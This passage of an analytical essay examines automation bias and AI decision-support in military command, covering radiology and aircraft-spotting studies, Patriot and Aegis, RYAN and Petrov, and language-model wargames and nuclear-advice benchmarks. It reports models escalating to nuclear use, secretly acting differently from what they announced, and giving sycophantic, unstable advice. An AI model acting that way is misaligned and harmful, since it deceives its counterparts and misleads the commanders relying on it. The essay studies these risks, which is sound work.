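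A wrong all-clear may be harder to catch than a false alarm, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers typically found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time on those images. An officer whose map wrongly shows a wood as empty may also check it less closely and not request the drone flight that would have found tanks there.

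Specialists can benefit from AI advice too. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most, but in its own experiment on collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, which tested doctors on a disorder of the gullet, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after good AI advice. Experts were more likely to abandon a correct first answer, even though the AI had also been correct. This result is odd, but it shows that the value of *w* can be a problem for experts too.

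### Skill at the task and knowledge of AI

Radiologists' experience is mostly knowledge of the images they read. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge about AI itself affects reliance on it, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the adviser was described, also at random, as extensively tested or still in testing.

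People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about a technology become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they learn more. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is the least certain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

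Participants' skill at identifying aircraft may matter more for substitution. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. The most skilled participants followed a well-tested AI about 20 percent of the time and a poorly tested one 16 percent. The least skilled, who most needed help, followed both at about the same rate.

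In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, where participants could have checked the answer against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 percent of these rounds and civilians in 18.2 percent.

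The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser was extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. This result is hopeful for an army without recent wars. Cadets have not yet commanded units as officers, so people may be able to learn some healthy scepticism about a machine without having fought.

The reason for the difference is less clear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots were familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice, while the civilians scored 52 percent, little better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this gap, but perhaps not all of it.

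Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45 percent of cases. This number cannot serve as *w* because it appears to include every round in which participants kept their first answer after receiving correct advice, even if that answer was already right.

The researchers call their experiment the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend repeating it with sergeants and mid-career officers. Such a study could compare cadets with majors who have led a company. It would need a harder task, because matching a tail shape to a guide depends more on care and good eyesight than on military judgment.

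### Does a person improve on the machine?

A weak officer with a good machine may do much better than he would alone but still worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this was the usual pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine tests with different scoring systems, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each gap in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

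On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

One of the pooled experiments illustrates this with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90 percent with the AI. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. The same group did much worse at detecting fake hotel reviews. They got 55 percent right alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is below the AI's own accuracy, so their overrides did more harm than good. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging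 when to trust the machine, which fits the findings on the radiologists and the aircraft spotters.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

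For a command with weak officers, these averages support using the software. They also support removing the officer from the decision, since the machine alone often scored higher, but only where someone has measured the machine's accuracy on that task. The Air Force has published an accuracy figure for the best planning tool at Nellis, but nobody has a comparable one for software that predicts an enemy general's next move.

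Dividing tasks between officers and software might work better than having officers review the software's output. In over 95 percent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to rule out chance. In the 2026 review, division of labour was associated with better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this. A staff could let software calculate fuel and routes without asking a novice to approve each calculation, so that he can concentrate on questions where his judgement might help.

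### Patriot and Aegis

Training and procedure can lead a whole unit to trust or doubt its machines, whatever its members would do on their own. This went badly in the US Army's Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot uses radar to find and identify aircraft and missiles, and its manufacturer describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings. Two of the 11 Patriot launches in that war shot down allied aircraft, Breaking Defense reports, and three people died.

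*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for warships. Both can identify a contact, recommend that the crew fire, or fire automatically unless the crew stops them. The two systems' crews therefore had much the same technical means of checking the machine, but the Army and Navy taught them to use the machine differently.

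Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. This was sensible because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. But crews trained with "rote drills" more than practice in judgment, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, so they learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and that person approved firing at a misidentified aircraft. The crew had the authority to correct the error, but *c* in the formula was close to zero.

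John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. His conclusion also applies to experienced soldiers. A sergeant who is familiar with the system after ten years of rote drills may never have practised deciding that it was wrong.

The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified people help identify aircraft on Aegis, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft might be faulty, and advised crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. If time ran out, however, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy. The Navy's approach did not prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, even though Aegis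 had identified it correctly.

The comparison shows how an organisation can build reliance on automation into its routines, but it does not show that one service had the safer system. The Army and Navy face different threats, and shootdowns of this kind are too rare to compare their accident rates fairly. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays and software, which better training would not have fixed.

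The Patriot case is still a warning to forces with inexperienced officers about how they introduce software. If exercises reward speed and the system is nearly always right, officers will learn to approve what it shows them. Requiring their signature adds very little protection against its errors if nobody has taught them when to refuse.

### What civilian evidence cannot establish about war

Researchers can calculate *c* and *w* for radiologists because they know which patients had aneurysms. They can't do the same for commanders in a battle, because nobody can rerun it with the plan that the commander rejected. A military can plant known errors in an exercise and count how many officers notice them, but the result applies only to the kinds of errors it planted.

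Radiologists can also develop real expertise much more easily than officers who have to judge an enemy government's intentions. Even expert officers would miss many of the machine's errors in such forecasts, so the gap between novice and expert may be smaller than it is for aneurysms. This makes a wrong forecast more dangerous, and a command cannot solve the problem just by putting a more senior officer in charge of the software.

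An inexperienced officer may also miss the machine's mistakes because both learned about the enemy from the same scripted exercises. They will then tend to make the same mistakes, so the officer's agreement will raise confidence in the machine's advice without providing further evidence that it is right. Foreign training, old campaign histories or a posting to a different region might help him notice these mistakes by giving him a different source of knowledge, even if they did not make him a better planner overall.

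Real decisions also carry pressures that experiments and surveys do not. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. An officer who rejects a warning from a system his general admires risks more than a lawsuit. He may also be exhausted or under fire, and CSET warns that stress can make users' biases worse. A cadet answering an online survey for a small amount of course credit faces none of these pressures. Neither did the urban Chinese civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, so their answers are weak evidence of how a PLA captain would behave in front of his commander and political commissar.

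Finally, an enemy, unlike a tumour, can find out which decoys a system misreads and use more of them. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time in tests but only 30 percent of the time against a certain decoy. If the enemy makes half of all contacts such decoys, the system's accuracy falls to 60 percent, although the software has not changed. The invented novice's joint accuracy would drop from 90.1 to 63.4 percent, and he would have no more reason than before to doubt what he saw on the screen.

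## How could reliance on AI lead a command to misread an adversary?

A command can have every fact about an adversary's army right and still misjudge what the adversary intends. Suppose satellites show three armoured brigades driving towards a border. Software can count the vehicles and estimate when they will arrive. The brigades may be there to invade, to discourage an invasion by the neighbouring country, or to take part in an exercise held every autumn. For several days the images could look much the same in all three cases.

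### Why a troop movement has no fixed meaning

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why governments often misread their adversaries. He contrasted two accounts of how wars start. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it thinks its opponent is weak, so the opponent should show strength. In the spiral model, both governments mainly want to be safe. One sends troops to the border as a precaution, the other mistakes them for an invasion force and mobilises, and the first takes the mobilisation as proof that it was right to worry.

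The two models call for opposite responses. Sending reinforcements may stop an aggressor, but it will alarm a frightened neighbour. Jervis also found that leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe about the other side, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are clear to it.

In an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can easily use to lie, from indices, evidence that observers think it cannot easily manipulate. In February 2022 Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were going home after exercises, and it invaded days later. The announcement was easy to make, whereas moving field hospitals and blood supplies to a border is expensive and rarely necessary for an exercise. But a government might also move field hospitals there because it expects to be invaded.

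Before developers can train software on past crises, someone has to label each troop movement as an attack, an exercise or an act of deterrence. Attacks are easy to label afterwards, but deterrence is much harder because, when no war follows, historians can argue for decades about whether the other side ever meant to attack. A model trained on such labels learns the labellers' interpretations along with the facts.

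### A good detector whose warnings are mostly false

Suppose an adversary prepares an attack in 1 of every 1,000 weeks. A warning system detects 95 percent of these preparations and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, the system would catch 95 of the 100 real preparations and give 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 weeks. About 1.9 percent of its 5,090 warnings would be right.

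Most of the system's warnings would be false because the event it warns of is rare, just as most brain aneurysm alarms were false because few people have the condition. But a command would find it harder to learn from experience, because over a thousand weeks, or about 19 years, it could expect two or three false warnings a year and only one real warning in the whole period.

The warning is still useful because it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. That increase justifies sending a reconnaissance aircraft, but not mobilising. A command that mobilised at every warning would do so without cause about 50 times in 19 years, and a neighbour might respond by preparing for war.

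The same system gives different results in a crisis because attack preparations are more likely then. The detection rate is 95 percent throughout the table.

| Situation | Chance of attack preparations in a given week | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0.1% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Crisis | 10% | 5% | 67.9% |
| Crisis in which a frightened adversary takes precautions | 10% | 40% | 20.9% |

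The last row is closest to Jervis's spiral. A frightened adversary disperses its aircraft and calls up reservists. These steps resemble preparation for an attack, so false alarms increase just when the command is most inclined to believe them.

Software can do this arithmetic better than most people, but someone has to supply the initial estimate of 10 percent, which is a judgement about what the adversary intends. A commander who already thinks the chance of an attack is 50 percent would conclude from the warning in the last row that it is now about 70 percent. A more sceptical colleague who starts from 10 percent, using the same software and data, would arrive at 21 percent.

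If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also gave a warning in ordinary times, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 27 percent. But two programs that read the same news reports are not independent, so a warning from both may be hardly better evidence than a warning from one.

### RYAN, Petrov and the Vincennes

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, tried to calculate the danger of war with a computer model. The model was part of a programme called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from a secret American review completed in 1990, which the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, later published.

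The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, wrote the review. The review describes a program meant to measure objectively the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The program was supposed to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. According to the review, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and the Soviets depended heavily on it during the war scare.

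In early 1981 the KGB's computer estimate indicated that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. This was about right as a description of the long-term trend. The mistake was using relative strength to judge the danger of an attack. A country can fall behind its rival for decades while the rival has no intention of attacking it. Adding more elements to the model's 40,000 would not have fixed this. People had also chosen the weights, so a score that looked objective could reflect their fears.

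In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet armed forces responded with measures that Western intelligence had previously seen only in real crises, such as placing their air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American analysts had to interpret the alert, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board set out the rival readings: the Soviets might have been staging propaganda, fighting over power among themselves, or really afraid of a first strike.

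In December 1983, the National Security Archive recounts, a CIA analysis concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. Seven years later the board judged the fear genuine. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including the American missiles about to arrive in Western Europe, so the computer was at most one cause. The CIA's analysts made their mistake without a computer. RYAN also had an advantage over a leader's hunch because its weights were explicit, and a rival team could have changed them to see whether the alarm persisted, if anyone in the system had been free to try.

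In the same autumn, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov rejected a machine's warning while on duty at Serpukhov-15, an early-warning centre south of Moscow. Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* describes successive alarms in the early hours of 26 September 1983 indicating that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm, later explaining that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket launches.

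Petrov in effect compared how likely a report of five launches would be in a real attack with how likely it would be if the system were faulty. He could do this because he was an engineer who knew the system well, which had little to do with combat experience. His decision supports giving officers such knowledge and a second type of sensor. It is weaker evidence that officers generally override machines wisely, since people remember the case because he was right. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the warning.

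The USS Vincennes case is stronger evidence for machine analysis. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain fired. All 290 people on the airliner died. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

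A modern decision-support system might have prevented this by flagging that the reported descent contradicted the recorded altitude. The displays of the time did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, so the crew had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The ship's sensors could measure altitude, but no sensor on the Vincennes or at Serpukhov-15 could measure what the other side wanted, which is what the KGB hoped to learn from RYAN.

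### Language models in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of how language models and people behave when they have to reason about an adversary. The researchers used a wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams.

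In the first of two moves, players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon near Chinese militia vessels. By the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. Players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

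One alarming difference was that GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's three priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath also made no significant difference to the models' actions. To predict how a particular rival would behave, a command needs a tool that responds to such differences in character.

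These models are now obsolete, and newer ones do distinguish between opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

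At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random accident, built into the game to represent technical failure or miscommunication, escalated its less extreme choice.

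The models' mistakes about one another resemble those Jervis described. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for most of 18 turns and had sometimes threatened more than it carried out. On the next turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2, facing defeat at a deadline, chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini's inference was reasonable given what it had seen, but the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 would do. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. An analyst who had studied only its games without a deadline would have misjudged it as badly as Gemini did.

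GPT-5.2 misread Claude in a different way. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. GPT-5.2's written reasoning attributed this to poor self-control, while Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy that GPT-5.2 could not recognise because GPT-5.2 itself favoured consistency. The models' written reasons may not show how they reached their choices, but their forecasts were still wrong. When the models underestimated an opponent, they were off by an average of 135 to 179 points on a scale that put tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out war at 1,000.

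The game's rules explain part of the aggression. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would probably have lost, so the lack of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence.

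### Does a simulated leader behave like a real adviser?

Tests of models as advisers are more relevant than tests in which models run a country in a crisis, because nobody proposes to give a chatbot that role. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended a course of action from a fixed list. The researchers varied the state that the model advised and asked every question five times, which gave 380,560 responses.

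In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but between 8 and 23 percent of responses, depending on the model, recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

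DeepSeek's model was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25 percent of the questions. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to deploy DeepSeek's models, though not for nuclear advice. A headquarters would find this inconsistency hard to notice. If a model's output favors a threat in one run out of five, most officers who ask once will not see that answer. Two officers who each ask once will get conflicting advice 32 percent of the time, and each may assume that the model gives his answer consistently.

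The country's name affected the models' recommendations more than added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike. In otherwise identical situations, an average of 31 percent of the models' recommendations for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. But a staff that used the same questions to forecast North Korea's actions could not tell whether the higher figure came from knowledge of North Korean policy or from the country's reputation in the training data.

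Language can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a strategy game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the version where the nation was already winning and a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs.

In another test with the same English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese but not Chinese, so the results cannot show how a model would advise a Chinese staff working in Chinese.

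Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every scenario and language, and Gemini launched in every run of the two scenarios in which its side was not already winning. In the benchmark, all three almost never recommended nuclear use. Touchent had told the models that their leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory at no risk. The contrast is good evidence for the objection that simulated play may not predict how a model behaves as an adviser. A launch rate from one of these games depends too much on the set-up to serve as an estimate for a real headquarters.

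Real use also differs from all these tests. An officer is more likely to ask what a column of vehicles means than whether to launch a missile. He can supply documents, ask follow-up questions and ignore the answer. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use because it leaves out options such as private signalling or asking for more information. They also had no human answers to compare with the models', and experts might disagree with one another just as often. None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changed a real commander's decision.

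The instability is harder to dismiss, because several independent experiments with different designs found that small changes in wording, language or deadline changed the models' recommendations. This is a serious fault in a tool for reading an adversary, since a staff may change the answer just by how it phrases the question. But stability alone would not make the advice sound. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

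### Reading diplomacy from public sources

*China's AI Arsenal* warns that the forecasting tools the PLA requested, which draw on news and social media, could lead it to misread military and diplomatic signals. Some requests were for analysis of sentiment across the whole internet to guide emergency responses. Probasco and colleagues argue that if China comes to rely on such systems, the United States will have to develop new ways to send credible signals.

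Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington sends an aircraft carrier to the region as a warning and postpones a routine missile test to show that it does not want war. The carrier produces thousands of articles and posts, while the postponement gets a short notice. A system that measures hostility by the volume and tone of coverage would register the warning and almost miss the reassurance. A private message from the American ambassador would not appear in the data at all.

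Public statements cause a similar problem. A program could classify a senator's demand for war, a general's unauthorized remark and a secretary of state's agreed text all as American threats. An experienced diplomat gives the most weight to the secretary of state. A language model can probably make this distinction when asked, but a dashboard that reduces a million posts to one tension score may hide it from the officer. There is no public evidence that a PLA system has made this mistake, and the Georgetown researchers say the danger depends on China relying more on AI.

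Rivals can also tamper with public data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that the United States and its allies plant false indicators in open sources to disrupt the PLA's models, and that their forces manoeuvre unpredictably. Fake posts about a port closure are easy to produce, and a system that collects data automatically may absorb thousands of them before an analyst looks at one. Making a satellite record a fleet that isn't there is much harder. Jervis's distinction therefore suggests giving most weight to evidence that an adversary would find hard to fake.

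The recommendation conflicts with the aim of sending clear signals, because a government that fills public sources with false indicators makes its own true ones harder to believe. It also can't be sure what effect the deception will have. False data could tempt Beijing to attack if they make American forces look unready, or start the kind of spiral that Able Archer risked if they make those forces look ready to strike. The planner would have to predict how a secret model weighs each indicator and how Chinese leaders would react to its output.

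China could even deceive itself with its own propaganda. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for tools to generate and detect deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and to influence opinion. If one office spreads false stories abroad while another uses software to measure public feeling from foreign posts, the second office may report the propaganda as evidence of what the public feels.

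### Could software notice what leaders ignore?

Human judgement does not compare well with AI in reading an adversary. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the data on their screens were correct. The leaders Jervis describes explain away evidence that doesn't fit their beliefs. A program can keep an unwelcome possibility in its analysis and recalculate its likelihood every hour. It can also match current activity to an exercise that looked exactly the same last autumn.

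Payne's games give this argument some support. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. A tired or angry leader could benefit from such a reminder. But in another, Claude identified the same kind of spiral and still escalated to an expanded nuclear campaign, on the grounds that backing down would encourage other rivals. Gemini once noted that an opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat, and the game ended in nuclear war.

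The benefit therefore depends on what happens after the software detects the signal. If an officer asks a general-purpose chatbot to confirm what his general already believes, a sycophantic answer can reinforce that belief. A leader who would dismiss an intelligence officer's warning can also dismiss a program's, probably with less political risk. The software also produces many false warnings, and an inexperienced officer has less to go on than an experienced one when deciding which unwelcome warning to argue for with his superiors.

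### What could reduce the danger

A system could report its evidence instead of a verdict, for example how much more often field hospitals appear before attacks than before exercises. The commander would then have to combine this evidence with his own estimate of the adversary's intentions, and a colleague could challenge either one separately. This would not help much if neither the commander nor the colleague had grounds for a sensible estimate.

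Staffs can also follow practices that Jensen and colleagues recommend to researchers, such as asking the same question several times and changing the country's name. If the advice changes between runs, an officer knows not to treat it as settled. Repeating a question takes little effort, but matching answers may all contain the same mistake.

Governments can make their signals harder to miss by sending them through several channels. In the Taiwan example, Washington could announce the postponed test at a press conference, tell the Chinese embassy and call the PLA on a military line. A classifier might misread one of these, but a person in Beijing would have received the others. This works only if the PLA answers the call and China's leaders trust the person who took it more than the classifier's score.

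Binding limits on the models themselves look much less practical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will not make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use. It concludes that governments therefore could not realistically enforce an arms control agreement if such models helped make their decisions. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to examine a model they would need access to a rival's most secret software, which its developers could change the next day.

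This is one reason Probasco and colleagues call for talks between Washington and Beijing on the responsible use of decision-support systems. They expect no binding commitments but hope the talks will eventually produce norms and minimum technical standards. Beijing may have some interest in such talks. According to a CSET notice, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles and found many defence experts worried that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation. The same notice describes China as reluctant to manage military crises responsibly with the United States.

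Both governments are among the seven nuclear-armed states that, by Jensen and colleagues' count, have already said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment would not have prevented a problem like RYAN, in which people kept control of the decision but a computer's output helped convince them that they were in danger.

The United States and China had resumed talks by the autumn of 2026. After a September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments planned a further exchange by November. The talks will reduce the danger of misread signals only if they cover the software that interprets an adversary's moves, which attracts less attention than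 superintelligence but which the PLA is already seeking to buy.

A modest agreement could still help. If each side gave notice of its exercises, and this cut the false-alarm rate in the first example from 5 to 1 percent, the share of warnings that were correct would rise from 1.9 to 8.7 percent. More than nine in ten would still be false, so the two sides would also need to agree that an officer will call his counterpart before anyone acts on a warning. An aggressor could lie on that call, as Russia lied about its exercises in 2022, but a frightened government could explain itself.

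## What do rules on human judgment require?

Most official rules on military AI keep a person in charge of the use of force, but they are less clear about what that person must know. Many of them cover weapons but not the software that advises commanders. The US standard in Directive 3000.09 deserves the closest reading because the argument in Foreign Affairs contrasts the PLA with a US military that relies on trained and experienced people.

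### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The core rule of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets once activated, so the human judgment may consist of deciding where and when to switch it on.

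The glossary defines "failure", "target selection" and "operator", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiment, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023. He told Breaking Defense that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

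Under those requirements, developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for further input. After the weapon enters service, the Pentagon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. This monitoring directly addresses context shift. For example, a decoy that fools the weapon's sensors would be a good reason to test it again.

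The armed services must also certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do and how to use it lawfully. Training must cover its limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. A crew that had practised only approving whatever the screen showed, as some Patriot crews had before 2003, would not meet that requirement.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon's controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment.

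Many weapons are exempt from this review because it does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised autonomous ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit the second exemption when they defend a base or a ship, though the testing and training rules still cover them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in an urgent case. The waiver clause does not mention the basic design rule, so that rule presumably still applies.

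### Why advice can fall outside the rule

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It doesn't define a weapon system, and refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary instead. The definition matters because some of the functions the directive covers closely resemble decision support. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank selected ones by priority. The directive covers that ranking function when it is part of a missile battery, but probably not when it runs on an analyst's computer at headquarters.

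Suppose the brigade at the river crossing uses software to rank 40 enemy vehicles on the far bank. An officer picks one, and a crew fires a guided missile at it. The directive applies to the missile, which is a semi-autonomous weapon, but not to the software that ranked the vehicles. If the brigade instead sends armed drones to attack any vehicle of a certain model, the drones are autonomous weapons, because the directive does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target group that an operator has selected.

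The rule would apply even less to software that had recommended crossing at that point or predicted that the enemy would not defend it. Such software has no weapon attached, though its advice could determine whether the brigade fights at all. Forecasting systems that could lead a command to misread an adversary therefore fall almost entirely outside the best-known American standard.

Some analysts want to change this boundary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, target selection and weapons should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring the ranking program under the directive, but probably not a program that forecasts unrest or drafts supply plans. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add decision support to the directive explicitly. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each attack on an AI-generated target, and they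 want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage.

Their proposal would close much of the gap, but "carefully" raises the same problem as "appropriate". An officer with 240 targets to review in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. Two minutes may be plenty for a tank in an open field but far too little for a house in a city.

### Which rules still apply

The law of armed conflict applies whether a scout or a program identifies the target. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

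These duties fall on people, so an officer cannot meet them just by citing a machine's confidence score. But the amount of checking that is feasible depends partly on time, and officers have less time to check when their headquarters uses AI to speed up its attacks.

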